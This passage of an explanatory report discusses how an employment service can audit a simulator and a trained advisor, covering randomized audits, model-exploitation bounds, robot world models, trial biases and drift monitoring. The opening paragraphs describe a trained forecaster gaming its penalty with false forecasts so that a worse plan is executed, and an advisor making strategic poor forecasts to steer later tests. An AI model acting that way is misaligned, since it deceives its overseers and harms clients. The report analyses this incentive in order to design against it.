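The arithmetic of inverse weighting applies here unchanged because it depends on the lottery, not on anyone's beliefs or motives. The same bad incentive also arises if the service uses reinforcement learning to train a forecaster whose predictions determine which plan caseworkers execute.

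Suppose the service penalises the forecaster by the squared residual of the executed plan. An honest forecast for a plan with a 52% chance of success has an average penalty of 0.25. A plan that succeeds only 5% of the time is much easier to predict, with an average penalty of 0.05. The forecaster can reduce its penalty by predicting 5% for that plan and 4% for all the others, so that the worse plan ranks first and is executed. With a lottery over all five plans and inverse weights, these false forecasts would raise the average penalty. A coin flip between the top two would not be enough, because the forecasts for the other three would never be tested. Fitting a forecaster to a fixed set of past records does not create this incentive, because its predictions can't affect which records it is scored on.

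The result about recommendations also applies to a trained advisor. If the service always follows the advisor, it can reward each recommendation with its real outcome, *Y*, without any weights. The advisor then has no reason to recommend a plan that is worse than another it has learned about. But unlike a human expert, who starts with beliefs, a trained advisor has to learn from outcomes, and it can't learn that apprenticeships work if nobody gets one. The service therefore still has to randomize some decisions so that the advisor can learn, even when honesty doesn't require it.

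The assumptions about experts transfer less well. A risk-neutral expert considers only the expected reward, but training adjusts the advisor in small steps based on noisy rewards, so a few rewards multiplied by 25 can push it in the wrong direction. An advisor whose reward covers several rounds also isn't myopic, so it could learn to make a poor forecast now if that changes which plans the service tests later. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies decision-market scoring to learning agents in tasks where a system picks one action per case and sees only that action's result. The employment service has the same kind of task, but there the agents' mistakes harm clients.

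### Why training makes an audit stale

Training the advisor on corrected scores can make the correction out of date. In the example with clerks, the mean residual over the audited placements is zero after the correction. But placements still score too high for clerks, so the retrained advisor recommends them to more clerks and fewer other people. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to the errors that the correction left. If clerks go from half to 90% of placements, the mean residual falls to −0.08, even though the simulator hasn't changed.

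Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem for controllers trained on a learned model. They consider a *batch* method, which collects data once, fits a model to it, and trains a policy in the model. They measure performance by cost, so lower is better, and prove that

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{oc}} + \frac{c(\hat\pi)+c(\pi')}{2}\,H\,\epsilon .$$

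Here $J$ is a policy's real cost, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, and $\pi'$ is any comparison policy. $\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$ is how much better $\pi'$ does than $\hat\pi$ inside the model, $\epsilon$ is the model's average prediction error on its training data, and $H$ is a constant that grows with the length of the task and the range of costs. For any policy, $c$ is the largest ratio, across all pairs of a situation and an action, of how often the pair occurs under the policy to how often it occurs in the data. In the earlier example, where the share of clients who quit a course halfway rose from 2% to 40%, $c$ would be at least 20 on the old data.

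The factor $c(\pi')$ is unavoidable, because no method can match a policy that relies on situations nobody has explored. The factor $c(\hat\pi)$ arises because the training data came from something other than the trained policy. It can be very large, since a model with little data about a situation may badly underestimate its cost, and training then steers the policy toward that situation.

### Train, audit, refit and repeat

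Ross and Bagnell remove that penalty with a loop:

1. Train a policy in the current model.
2. Collect new data from the real system, half by running that policy and half from a separate source of exploration, such as an expert's demonstrations.
3. Refit the model to all the data collected so far.
4. Repeat.

The bound for this loop does not contain $c(\hat\pi)$. Given enough rounds and good training within each model, the remaining gap is $c(\pi')H$ times the smallest average error that any single model of the chosen kind could achieve on the pooled data. The bound applies to the best policy from all the rounds, or to a random mixture of the policies from those rounds, but not necessarily to the last policy. The loop can still fail if no model of the chosen kind fits the data well.

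The exploration half matters because a model could otherwise fit the policy's own data well and neglect everything else. Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on aerobatic manoeuvres, using a simulator in place of a real helicopter. On the hovering task, the loop outperformed the batch method with each of three sources of exploration data, while the batch method did well with only one of them. An older method, which used expert demonstrations only in the first round, improved at first and then stopped improving.

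After adopting the advisor, the employment service could imitate this by giving 200 people their top-ranked plan and another 200 a plan drawn at random from all five. About 160 people in the second group would get a plan other than the top one. With the mean shortfall of 0.15 used earlier, about 24 fewer people would find work. Each round takes at least six months, so the service could complete at most two a year.

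The service can also limit how much the advisor changes in each round. If the advisor gives each plan a probability, and retraining at most doubles each probability, the scores' average absolute error can at most double. Language-model developers sometimes add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, which works similarly but does not guarantee a fixed limit for every case.

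### Searching for the worst exploit

In Ross and Bagnell's loop, the policy finds the model's errors as a side effect of training. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose searching for them deliberately. They judge a simulator by the policy whose simulated and real results differ most, and look for the simulator that makes this worst difference as small as possible:

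$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\big| .$$

$V_\pi(M)$ is the policy's average total reward in the real environment $M$, and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ is the same figure in the simulator.

Trying every policy is impossible, so they define a second task, the *Error-MDP*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task with several steps.) It takes place in the real environment, but the agent's reward at each step is the simulator's error in predicting what happens next. Their theorem states that

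$$\max_{\pi}\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\big| \;\le\; \gamma L\,\max_{\pi}V_\pi(M_{\text{err}}),$$

where $V_\pi(M_{\text{err}})$ is the total error that a policy encounters, γ is a discount below 1 for later steps, and *L* limits how sharply a policy's simulated value can change between similar situations. Looking for the policy that encounters the most error is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, so existing algorithms can attempt it.

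The theorem gives only an upper bound, although Dann and colleagues call it a duality and describe the two problems as equivalent. If even the best error-seeking policy encounters little error, no policy can exploit the simulator much. But the simulator may still be safe when that policy encounters a lot of error, because errors can cancel or concern things that don't affect the result. For example, a policy rewarded for prediction errors might seek out a television showing static in the background, which Dann and colleagues mention as hard to predict and irrelevant to the task.

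The algorithm repeatedly estimates where the simulator is wrong, collects data there, and refits the simulator. In the first experiment, the starting data covered the most sensitive situations poorly. In five control tasks, the algorithm reduced the error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary fitting. In the pendulum task, it reduced that error from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076. Ordinary fitting used only the starting data, so some of the gain probably came from having new data.

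A second experiment was fairer because both methods collected a million steps of data. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks, while those trained in the ordinary method's simulators failed in three.

The "real" environment in these experiments was also software, so a million steps were easy to run. The employment service has only 400 executions a year, but it could still apply the idea on a small scale through active sampling.

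### Robots trained in learned simulators

Robotics researchers have recently run similar loops with physical machines. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), early methods trained a policy in a fixed learned simulator, and later ones improve the simulator and the policy together.

The simulators need correcting partly because they are too optimistic. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) gives an example in which a learned simulator predicted that a robot would lift a cup and empty it, while a reference simulator given the same actions showed the robot failing to pick up the cup. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes this optimism to training on demonstrations, which contain few failures.

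Guo and colleagues have a physical robot arm attempt tasks such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts, then use the results to refit both the simulator and the model that judges success. They generate many simulated attempts, train the policy on those judged successful and on the successful real attempts, and repeat. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. Simulated attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points, which suggests that most of the gain came from the real ones.

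*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that two rounds raised success from 13.3% to 50.0% on one real task and from 26.7% to 53.3% on another. Each rate comes from 30 physical attempts, and the 95% interval for the second gain runs from about 3 to 51 percentage points. The paper also plots success on the real-world tasks during training, but those curves come from the learned simulator, so they don't show how the robot itself improved.

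*WoVR* (2026) refits its simulator only occasionally, using a limited number of attempts by the improved policy. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects its simulator continually while the policy trains, because an improving policy moves into the situations the simulator has seen least. It also rewinds the simulator to earlier decisions and tries alternatives. It beat the strongest competing method by 10.67 points at extracting blocks, 11.11 at tossing balls and 11.85 at tabletop curling. Within eight hours of training with one robot, it passed the average human player's success rate at ball tossing and curling. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the continual correction contributed.

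*WoVR+* (2026) compared simulated and real success rates for two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 attempts per policy and task in each setting. The correlation was 0.97. Training on successful simulated attempts then raised success from 71% to 91% when the robot always started from the same positions, but only from 72.66% to 76.56% when the positions varied. This is a high correlation, but it is based on only six pairs of rates and, like ContextSim's, would not reveal a simulator that was consistently too optimistic. The researchers also measured it before any reinforcement learning in the simulator, so no policy could yet have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. Repeating the comparison with the policies produced by that training would be more informative.

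## How audits mislead and when to repeat them

Even after a fair draw, what caseworkers, clients and employers do can distort an audit's result. A result that was right when the service measured it may also be wrong two years later.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss trial that guarded against several of these problems. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly split about 2,000 refugee cases, each a person or a family, into two halves. For one half, placement officers received a canton recommended by an algorithm that predicted employment. For the other half, they received a canton picked at random in a way that imitated usual practice. Officers could override either recommendation.

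### Caseworkers override the draw

Suppose the employment service flips a coin between the top two plans in 1,000 cases, and the plans are equally good. Each plan is drawn for 500 clients, half of them keen and half discouraged. As in the earlier example, keen clients have a 70% chance of a job and discouraged clients 34%. Caseworkers accept every draw of the top plan, but of the 250 keen clients who draw the runner-up, they move 100 to the top plan.

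| How the analyst compares the plans | Top plan: found work | Runner-up: found work | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cases that followed the draw | 260 of 500 (52%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 4.5 points |
| By the plan people received | 330 of 600 (55%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 7.5 points |
| By the plan people drew | 260 of 500 (52%) | 260 of 500 (52%) | none |

The first two comparisons make the runner-up look worse because it lost 100 of its best prospects. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) describes the misunderstanding behind the first. The effect of following a protocol is the effect if everybody had followed it, which can differ from the effect among those who did. *The potential for bias in principal causal effect estimation* (2011) similarly warns about the second kind of comparison, in a trial where surgeons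 could overrule the randomized treatment.

The third comparison, *analysis by assignment*, compares the two groups as the coin assigned them. It estimates what happens when the service assigns a plan that staff may overrule. Researchers in child protection chose to estimate this effect in *Better Together?* (2025) because workers could ignore the algorithm they were testing. But the effect depends on how often people comply. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (2019) gives the example of a trial that invited people to a screening colonoscopy. About 30% declined, so the effect of the invitation may differ in a population where fewer people decline.

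An analyst can sometimes recover the effect of the plan itself by dividing the difference between the assigned groups by the share of people whose plan the coin flip determined. If that share is 80% and the runner-up is five points worse for those people, the groups differ by four points, and dividing by 0.8 gives five. Bansak and colleagues used this method. The algorithm's recommendation raised the share of cases placed in its chosen canton by about 88 percentage points, so dividing the 2.2-point difference between the assigned groups by 0.88 gives an effect of 2.5 points for the cases whose placement the recommendation changed.

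The division is valid only if the draw affects people solely through the plan they follow. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which pessimistic job-seekers largely ignored the suggested occupations, yet their prospects of finding work improved. Dividing by the share who followed the suggestions would credit the whole improvement to those few people.

Overrides are a bigger problem for estimating simulator bias, because calculating a residual requires the outcome of the plan the simulator scored. Suppose the 400 plans in the trial phase all score 0.60, and the clients are again half keen and half discouraged, so the true bias is −0.08. Caseworkers carry out the plan for 180 of the 200 keen people but only 100 of the 200 discouraged ones. Of those 280 people, 160 (57%) find work, so the bias seems to be only −0.03. Adding the other 120 outcomes doesn't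 fix this, because those people followed different plans. If the recommended plan would have failed for all 120, its true success rate is 40%, and if it would have worked for all of them, the rate is 70%. Without further assumptions, the bias could be anywhere from −0.20 to +0.10.

If caseworkers overrode only 3% of draws, that range would be three points wide. Officers in the Swiss refugee trial followed about 97% of recommendations in both groups. They decided from files without meeting the refugees, so they had less private information than a caseworker who interviews a client.

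The service can spot the problem by comparing the assigned and followed plans in its log, especially if overrides are concentrated in one group of clients. To reduce overrides, caseworkers should exclude unsuitable plans before the draw. Behncke and colleagues warn that removing discretion altogether can damage caseworkers' motivation and waste what they know. Excluding plans beforehand uses that knowledge without spoiling the comparison, although the audit then covers only the plans that remain.

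Some clients never start any plan. *Using modified intention-to-treat as a principal stratum estimator* (2022) shows that leaving them out of the analysis can be harmless if the draw did not affect whether they started. The service can therefore leave out a client who moves abroad before learning the result of the draw, but not one who refuses to start after learning it.

The draw can also go wrong. In the child-protection trial, a coding error made the randomization of a small subset of cases depend on the number of siblings, and the researchers had to adjust for it. Comparing the groups' ages and work histories after the first few weeks can reveal such errors in time to correct them.

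### Outcomes arrive late or not at all

Suppose 208 of the 400 people in the audit find work and 192 don't. The service learns the outcomes of 198 people who find work but only 144 who don't, perhaps because people without good news stop answering. The success rate is 58% among the 342 known outcomes, compared with 52% among all 400 people. With scores of 0.60, the estimated bias shrinks from −0.08 to −0.02.

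A large number of missing outcomes is the first warning that an audit may mislead. Similar losses in both groups distort the comparison between plans less than they distort the measured success rates. If outcomes are missing for 15% of each group and none of those people has work, a true success rate of 52% is measured as 61% in both groups. The comparison is only slightly off, but the estimate of simulator bias is wrong by nine points.

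The best remedy is an official register that doesn't rely on replies. Bansak and colleagues used employer-reported records and lost track of only 2.5% of adults in one group and 2.3% in the other. Without a register, the service can draw 20 of its 58 missing clients at random and try hard to find them. If 17% of them have work, the service can apply that rate to all 58, which brings the overall estimate back to 52%. An estimate from 20 people is rough, but better than assuming that missing clients resemble the rest.

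Delay causes a similar error because successes can be recorded before failures. Three months after the draw, 120 of the 400 might have found work, but nobody can count as a failure until six months have passed. An analyst who used only the settled cases would find a 100% success rate. The cut-off for including cases should therefore depend on the date of the draw. Bansak and colleagues analysed the first 2,000 cases with complete three-year outcomes, in the order the lottery had assigned them.

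### A quick proxy replaces the real outcome

Managers who judge plans by early results to avoid a long wait may miss effects that appear later. In the refugee trial, an evaluation after six or twelve months would have found no effect, because employment was almost the same in both groups during the first year. By month 36, the share of cases with an adult in work was 5.2 percentage points higher in the algorithm's group, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 9.2.

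The choice of measure also mattered. Under the algorithm, the share of cases in which anyone had worked at all rose by 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, while the share in which someone had kept one job for six months rose by 5.6 points. Bansak and colleagues had not planned the month-36 and six-month-job measures, so these results deserve some caution. Their planned measure, the share of months worked over three years, rose by 2.2 points from 22.3%, and its interval barely excluded zero.

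Early results can also overstate lasting benefits. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied job-search help for young, educated job-seekers in France. After eight months, those assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job, but the gains did not last.

A proxy has to predict the later outcome equally well for every plan. Suppose 60% of people on subsidised placements are in work after three months, compared with 20% of those on courses, only because the placement is itself a job. If the rates after a year are 45% and 55%, employment at three months ranks the plans wrongly. The service can test its proxies, including its own six-month outcome, by following some audited clients for two or three years and comparing early and late results for each plan.

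### Clients compete for the same jobs

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 job-seekers compete for 500 vacancies. A course makes its graduates more attractive to employers, and the simulator scores it 0.60. In a small audit, 40 people take the course and 24 find work, so the mean residual is zero. Four of those jobs would otherwise have gone to the other 960 people, whose success rate falls from 50% to 49.6%, a drop far too small to notice. If all 1,000 people take the course, there are still only 500 jobs, so the success rate is 50% and the simulator's score is ten points too high.

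Randomizing whole offices, as suggested earlier, would show the effect of full use. Crépon and colleagues also measured the effect of partial use. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job-seekers to help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose which job-seekers in each market would get help. If untreated people do worse where more job-seekers get help, the programme is moving jobs from them to the people it helps. Crépon and colleagues found that some of the gains came at the expense of untreated job-seekers, particularly where jobs were scarce, and that the programme had very little net benefit.

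In the refugee trial, the migration authority gave each group an identical set of places, which kept the two groups from competing for places in popular cantons. Refugees in the same canton could still compete for jobs. Splitting the places also left the algorithm with only half the cases and places to match, so Bansak and colleagues expect it to find better matches in a full rollout. A small trial can therefore understate the results of full use as well as overstate them.

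### Audited cases get extra care

Caseworkers who know that head office is watching a case may phone the client more often. If the extra calls raise the success rate from 52% to 58%, a simulator bias of −0.08 looks like −0.02.

Once the service has adopted the advisor, it can easily compare the success rates of the about 500 people a year who draw the top plan in the coin flip and the other 9,000 who get it without a draw. The rates should match apart from chance, and the comparison would detect a true difference of about 6.4 points 80% of the time. Contact logs may reveal extra attention sooner.

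The best prevention is to hide which cases are in the audit. In the refugee trial, officers saw every recommendation in the same format, and neither they nor the refugees knew which procedure had produced it. The employment service can do the same after adoption by displaying every assigned plan in the same way. In its trial phase, however, caseworkers will recognise the advisor's plans, so the service should have a central team do the follow-up and set the same schedule of meetings for everyone.

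### The labour market changes

The refugee trial began just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Bansak and colleagues found no detectable effect for people placed in 2020 and 2021, but for those placed in 2022 and 2023, the share of months worked rose by 3.9 percentage points (interval 1.1 to 6.7). In the early years, the predictions barely distinguished between the cantons the algorithm recommended most often, but in the later years, refugees did better in cantons with higher predictions.

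The researchers retrained the models about every three months, but this could not fix the problem quickly because the models predicted employment over three years. Three-year outcomes from the pandemic were not available until it was over.

The comparison between periods was not planned in advance, and its p-value was 0.039 with statistical adjustment and 0.070 without. The pandemic is still a plausible explanation, since many refugees work in restaurants and hotels. An evaluation of the 2020 placements alone could have led the authority to abandon a system that worked two years later. The opposite mistake can happen if a simulator passes an audit shortly before the job market changes.

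### Four responses to drift

Parikh and colleagues study how an operator should respond when a simulator built from past data may no longer fit. They consider many similar units, such as shops or vending machines, whose results depend on something the operator can't see, such as local demand. Drift means that this hidden factor changes after the operator has built the simulator. They compare four strategies:

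- *Keep the policy* that was best in the original simulator.
- *Recalibrate* the simulator regularly, using only the outcomes of the actions that the current policy takes.
- *Explore* by trying other actions on any unit at any time.
- *Experiment* by trying other actions at random on a sample of units, for a period fixed in advance.

The strategies available to the operator depend on a single budget for lost value. Before trying other actions, the operator uses the latest version of the simulator to calculate how much value those actions would lose compared with the current policy. A budget of zero allows only the first two strategies, a limited budget allows experiments, and an unlimited one allows exploration.

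The budget limits the loss that the simulator predicts for an experiment. Parikh and colleagues prove that the expected real loss is at most the budget plus an amount that grows with the number of tested units and with the simulator's errors about the tested actions. If the simulator is accurate, the budget also limits the expected real loss, but if it badly overrates those actions, the real loss can be much larger than the budget. This is a good reason to start with a small experiment.

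### Why some drift is invisible

Suppose a shop's usual order earns €100 a day. A larger order would earn €96 at first, but that amount rises by €1 for each day the shop keeps placing the usual order. After four days the larger order is the better choice, but the shop's own figures haven't changed. However often the operator recalibrates, the simulator's value for larger orders stays the same.

Parikh and colleagues prove that the loss in this kind of example, compared with the best policy planned in advance, is at least

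$$D\left(\frac{T+1-T_0}{2}\right)^2-\frac{D}{4},$$

where $D$ is the improvement per day, $T_0$ is the day on which the two actions become equal, and the days run from 0 to $T$. For the shop, this is about €100 when the example runs for 20 days from that point and about €400 when it runs for 40. The loss grows with the square of the time because the missed advantage gets larger and lasts longer.

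Recalibration can sometimes detect hidden drift if the simulator links actions through a shared cause. For example, if the operator can tell from sales at the usual order sizes how many shops have high demand, they can work out what larger orders would earn without trying them. This works when the available data all support the same best action. An experiment can help when they don't, or when the market keeps changing faster than recalibration can follow.

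If there is no such link, detection has an unavoidable price. Imagine two worlds that differ only in what happens after an action that the current policy never takes. Their records are identical until someone tries that action, so no analysis of the records can tell the worlds apart. Suppose that, if nothing has changed, each trial of the action loses at least $\ell$. A test with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ and a probability $\beta$ of missing a real change then has an expected loss of at least

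$$\ell\,(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

when nothing has changed. With a loss of 0.04 jobs per trial, a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% chance of missing the change, this comes to 0.03 jobs. That is only a minimum, and it ignores the noise in real outcomes. For the 1,290 people on the runner-up plan in the earlier calculation, a real shortfall of four points would mean about 52 fewer in work.

### When extra data paid off for vending machines

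Parikh and colleagues compared the strategies in a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. Each day, an operator chose one of six order sizes for each machine. Demand could be low, medium or high, and in most scenarios it shifted after the operator had built the simulator. In some zones it rose above what the old policy stocked, so ordinary sales data did not show the rise.

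The researchers varied the speed of the shift, the number of zones it reached, how much of it appeared in ordinary data, and the cost of overstocking. The table shows how much each strategy gained over keeping the old policy when overstocking was expensive. The first two rows are medians over five shift speeds, in scenarios where ordinary data did not show the shift in the two most affected zones. The last row is a single scenario without a shift. The two exploration methods are those described earlier for recommender systems.

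| What happened to demand | Recalibrate | Explore (upper confidence bound) | Explore (Thompson sampling) | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted in two zones | +16.0% | −5.4% | −42.4% | +11.1% |
| Shifted in all nine zones | +50.9% | +34.8% | +49.7% | +72.0% |
| Did not change | +0.7% | −26.4% | −94.7% | −1.1% |

Experiments did best when the shift reached every zone. Even then, they clearly beat recalibration only at moderate speeds, where the recalibrated simulator lagged behind the market. Thompson sampling did best at the two slowest speeds.

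Extra data was not worth collecting in several other situations. When overstocking was cheap, no strategy gained more than 1% if two zones shifted. If all nine shifted, gains of about 3% were possible, but recalibration could achieve them without experiments. When overstocking was expensive but only two zones changed, recalibration did better than experiments because ordinary sales were enough to identify the best orders. When nothing changed, experiments usually did about 2% worse than recalibration. In a smaller fleet of 27 machines, where the shift reversed every 256 days, the experiments' lead over recalibration fell to 2%.

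The simulator was useful for deciding whether to run a test and estimating what it would cost. It was less useful for choosing between tests, since picking by simulated gain did no better than picking at random when the shift was widespread and hidden.

These results come from an invented fleet with no real data, and the main figures use expected sales, without random variation from machine to machine. The researchers tuned the experiments on nine of the 25 scenarios in each group, then evaluated them on all 25. The exploration methods used the same settings throughout, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

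The employment service is most like the case in the second row of the table, because a wrong plan is expensive and a recession affects every office at once, so it has good reason to keep testing a few lower-ranked plans. But its outcomes take six months to arrive, not a day, so it would respond much more slowly than the simulated operator.

### When to audit again

The service should write down in advance which changes will lead to a new audit. It can often reuse old outcomes before collecting new ones.

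| What changed | What to do with existing data | When to run a new audit |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor | Run the old and new versions on last year's cases and count the changed recommendations | More than 10% change |
| The simulator | Rescore the audited cases that the new version did not train on | The bias has moved by 0.05, or more than 10% of recommendations change |
| The mix of clients | Reweight the old residuals to match the new mix | A group with fewer than 50 past executions has doubled its share |
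| Nothing visible | Keep a small standing audit | The standing audit signals a change, or two years have passed |

The 10% limit is a rule of thumb. If a tenth of the recommendations change and the new ones have a mean residual 0.30 lower than those they replace, the overall bias moves by 0.03, which is less than the margin of an audit with 400 executions. The limit would be too high if the changes all affected one vulnerable group.

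A service can sometimes reuse part of an old audit for a new advisor. Suppose the new advisor changes 20% of recommendations while the simulator and the job market stay the same. The service can then sample only the changed recommendations. If their mean residual is −0.20 and the old one for the unchanged recommendations is −0.08, the overall bias is 0.2 × −0.20 + 0.8 × −0.08, or about −0.10. The service should repeat the comparison after every round of training, because training steers the advisor towards the simulator's remaining errors.

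If the mix of clients changes, reweighting the old audit's results can often account for it. For example, if the bias is −0.25 for former clerks and −0.08 for everyone else, and clerks go from 10% to 30% of clients, the overall bias moves from about −0.10 to −0.13. But reweighting can't help with a kind of client who was rare in the old audit, or with a change in how employers treat the same clients.

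Repeating the audit at a fixed interval is meant to detect changes that don't appear in the service's files. For example, employers may stop hiring while the same kinds of people apply and receive the same scores. Two years is a reasonable starting interval for this service, which should shorten it if successive audits give very different results.

### What a 1% audit can detect

A standing audit of 1% of cases executes 100 recommendations a year. Suppose the first full audit measured a bias of −0.10 from 400 executions, and the bias then jumps to −0.20. At 95% confidence and 80% power, the service needs about 183 new outcomes to detect the change, allowing for the uncertainty in the first audit's estimate. The table shows how long that takes, including the six-month wait for the last outcome.

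| Share of cases in the standing audit | Time to enrol 183 people | Time until the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 months | 28 months |
| 2% | 11 months | 17 months |
| 4% | 5.5 months | 11.5 months |
| 10% | 2 months | 8 months |

A 1% audit would therefore detect a change of this size slowly, and even a very large audit would need at least six months. These times also assume that the analyst knows when the change happened and tests only once. A monthly test on all recent outcomes would mix results from before and after the change and raise more false alarms.

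A *cumulative-sum chart*, a standard method in factory quality control, does not require a date. The service starts a running total at zero. For each outcome it adds −0.15 minus the residual, and it resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. The figure −0.15 is halfway between the old bias of −0.10 and the bias of −0.20 that the service wants to detect. On average, each outcome lowers the total by 0.05 under the old bias and raises it by 0.05 under the new one.

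An alarm set at a total of about 5.3 gives roughly one false alarm per 1,000 outcomes, or one every ten years in a 1% audit. After the jump, the alarm takes about 83 outcomes on average, or 16 months (10 of enrolment and 6 of waiting). This is shorter than the 28 months in the table partly because it is an average delay and partly because it treats the old bias of −0.10 as exactly known.

Once caseworkers follow the advisor in every case, the service can detect the same change in the top plans much sooner if it has a register of employment. About 800 people start a top plan each month, so one week's clients provide enough outcomes, although the service still has to wait six months for them. The standing audit should then focus on plans that the advisor would not have chosen. Giving 1% of clients the runner-up means about four fewer jobs a year at a shortfall of 0.04, but it lets the service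 detect large changes in plans whose results it would otherwise not see.
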